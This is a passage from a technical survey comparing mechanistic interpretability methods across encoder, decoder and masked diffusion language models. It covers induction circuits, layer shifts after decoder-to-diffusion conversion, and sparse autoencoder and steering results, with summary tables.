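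These scores show what the models can do after further training, not what their original hidden states contain. Apparently nobody has yet published a comparison of probes or sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Ettin pairs. The pairs would be ideal for checking Li and Subramani's finding that word identity fades faster in encoders, because that finding came from models with different training data. Ettin also includes 236 training checkpoints for each model, so researchers could test when a property becomes readable and when it starts to affect the output.

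Neither study can separate the effect of attention from that of the training task, because the two change together. Neither included masked training with causal attention, which is possible, or next-word training with ordinary two-sided attention, which would be pointless because the model could copy the next word from its input.

### What diffusion models reveal

Masked diffusion models generate text like a decoder but combine masked training with two-sided attention, as BERT does. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether a difference between BERT and GPT depends on generating text. They can also train such a model and then hide part of the context to separate the effects of two-sided attention from those of masked training.

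Catruna and Radoi did this with a simple skill called induction, in which a model finds an earlier copy of the current context and repeats the word that appeared there. They trained small diffusion models and decoders with the same architecture and data. Each test text was 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens, so the models could not rely on their knowledge of language. The score was the average increase in the log probability of the right token compared with a text without repetition.

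With two layers, the decoder scored 3.46, or a roughly 32-fold increase in probability. The diffusion model scored 2.23 when it could use only the neighbouring tokens to the left of the mask, and 4.39 when it could use those on both sides. Its advantage therefore came from context on both sides, and masked training did not make it better with one-sided context. The comparison is imperfect because tokens more than four places to the right of the mask remained visible. The decoder also learned from every token in its training texts, while the diffusion model learned only from the hidden ones.

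The mechanism also differs because the diffusion model predicts at a [MASK] token, whose vector is the same everywhere and can't identify a match. Suppose the text contains "W X A Y" and later "W X [MASK] Y". A decoder predicts A at the second X, so it can use the vector of X as the query for finding the first X. In the diffusion model, one first-layer head instead copies information about X to the mask, and another copies information about Y. Second-layer heads use both to find A. Removing either first-layer head lowered the score of the two-layer models by about 2, from original scores of roughly 3.5 to 3.9.

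BERT could use the same mechanism, since it also predicts masked words from the context on both sides. But the models studied had at most three layers and no feed-forward blocks, and a skill tested on random tokens may work differently in ordinary text.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied larger models that started as decoders, with Dream built from Qwen2.5-7B and DiffuLLaMA from LLaMA-2-7B. For each model and task, they used integrated gradients to find the 1,000 connections between components that contributed most to the answer, then computed the average layer at which this contribution occurred.

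| Task | Qwen → Dream | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives an object | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Choose a later year | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Build a sum that reaches a target number | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The first two tasks need only earlier context, while the others depend on the whole text. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the original computation for the first kind of task and reorganises it for the second. The large shift towards early layers in the last two rows supports this, but the year task also moved by four to six layers. The overlap between connections was only 5% for the year task in the LLaMA pair, but 23% for the missing-phrase task in the Qwen pair, so the two kinds of task differ less clearly than the averages suggest.

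As Kong and colleagues acknowledge, attention, training task and data all changed during conversion, so the shift can't be attributed to any one of them. They also analysed only examples that both models answered correctly, which were about 20% of the examples in the arithmetic task. A circuit found in a decoder needs to be tested again after conversion, and this also applies to decoders that developers have turned into encoders for tagging or search.

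### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and two decoders, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Each dictionary had about 16,000 latents. For the diffusion models, they trained separate sets of dictionaries on masked and visible positions. The same choice arises with BERT, because the state at [MASK] represents a guess, while the state at a visible word such as "keys" mostly represents a known word.

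Replacing hidden states with the SAE's reconstruction usually raised the prediction loss in decoders. In the early layers of the diffusion models, it sometimes lowered the loss when few latents were active. A lower loss is useful in practice, but it is not evidence of a better explanation, because a faithful reconstruction should leave the model's predictions unchanged, including its mistakes.

For steering, they added a latent's direction and scored the resulting text by the increase in the concept plus 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity (a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model). The table shows the combined scores for Qwen and Dream with 80 active latents.

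| Layer | Qwen | Dream, masked positions | Dream, visible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Up to layer 14, steering increased the concept by about the same amount in both models, so the differences there come mostly from fluency. In the deepest layer, steering increased the concept much more in Dream (0.29 and 0.33) than in Qwen (0.03). But Wang and colleagues added the direction in each of Dream's 30 rounds of filling in words, while Qwen wrote its text in a single pass. The repeated steering could explain this gap even if the latents are equally good. BERT processes a text only once, so it would not have this advantage.

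Two-sided attention also affects how long an explanation remains valid. Once a decoder has processed a word, its hidden states are final. In Dream, the active latents at a position kept changing after the model had chosen the word there, because words filled in later could still affect that position. A list of active latents for "keys" in BERT likewise applies only to the complete text BERT received.

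Dictionaries trained on the original Dream worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version, except in layer 27. A dictionary trained on BERT's lower layers might therefore still work after fine-tuning, although training a classifier could change the model differently from instruction tuning.

### Do mechanistic methods suit decoders better?

Researchers use mechanistic interpretability to try to work out the steps of a model's computation from its components. Palikhe and colleagues consider it particularly well suited to decoders because causal attention makes information flow from left to right, so researchers can trace how earlier words affect later predictions. Their overview lists mechanistic methods only for decoders.

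In decoders, causal attention rules out many routes between positions and guarantees that some changes have no effect, and next-word prediction gives every position an output to explain. These properties make tracing easier, but the main operations (replacing a hidden state, removing an attention head and measuring the output) don't require either of them.

Results on encoders confirm this. Geiger and colleagues tested a whole algorithm on a BERT classifier, and Lu and colleagues traced a calculation similar to BM25 through a search encoder, down to individual heads. Catruna and Radoi found a two-sided circuit and confirmed it by removing its parts. These accounts are incomplete, as are many accounts of decoders. Palikhe and colleagues themselves note that ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits in decoders, can miss components and depends heavily on its settings.

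Much of the remaining gap exists because researchers have focused more on decoders. In its review of earlier work, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) lists circuit searches for decoders, but mainly studies of attention, probing and head removal for BERT. Catruna and Radoi also describe decoders as the field's main focus. The survey's examples of tools for encoders include BertViz and ExBERT, which display attention, while those for decoders include ACDC and the fact-editing method ROME. Wang and colleagues cite ready-made SAE collections for Llama and Gemma, which let researchers start work on those decoders without training a dictionary.

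The table separates differences that come from the models from those that come from the available tools.

| Method | Encoder | Decoder | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | A state can reflect the whole text | A state reflects only the text so far | Attention |
| Activation patching | Effects can reach every position | Effects reach only the same and later positions | Attention |
| Logit lens | Informative mainly at [MASK] | A next-word prediction at every position | Training task |
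| Attribution | [MASK] can serve as the baseline | No trained baseline, but one run covers every shortened text | Training task and attention |
| Steering | Measure word scores, classes or search results | Read or score the generated text | Type of output |
| Search for fluent inputs | Scoring fluency takes extra runs | One run gives activation and fluency | Training task |
| Sparse autoencoders | Researchers usually train their own | Ready-made collections for some models | Research effort |
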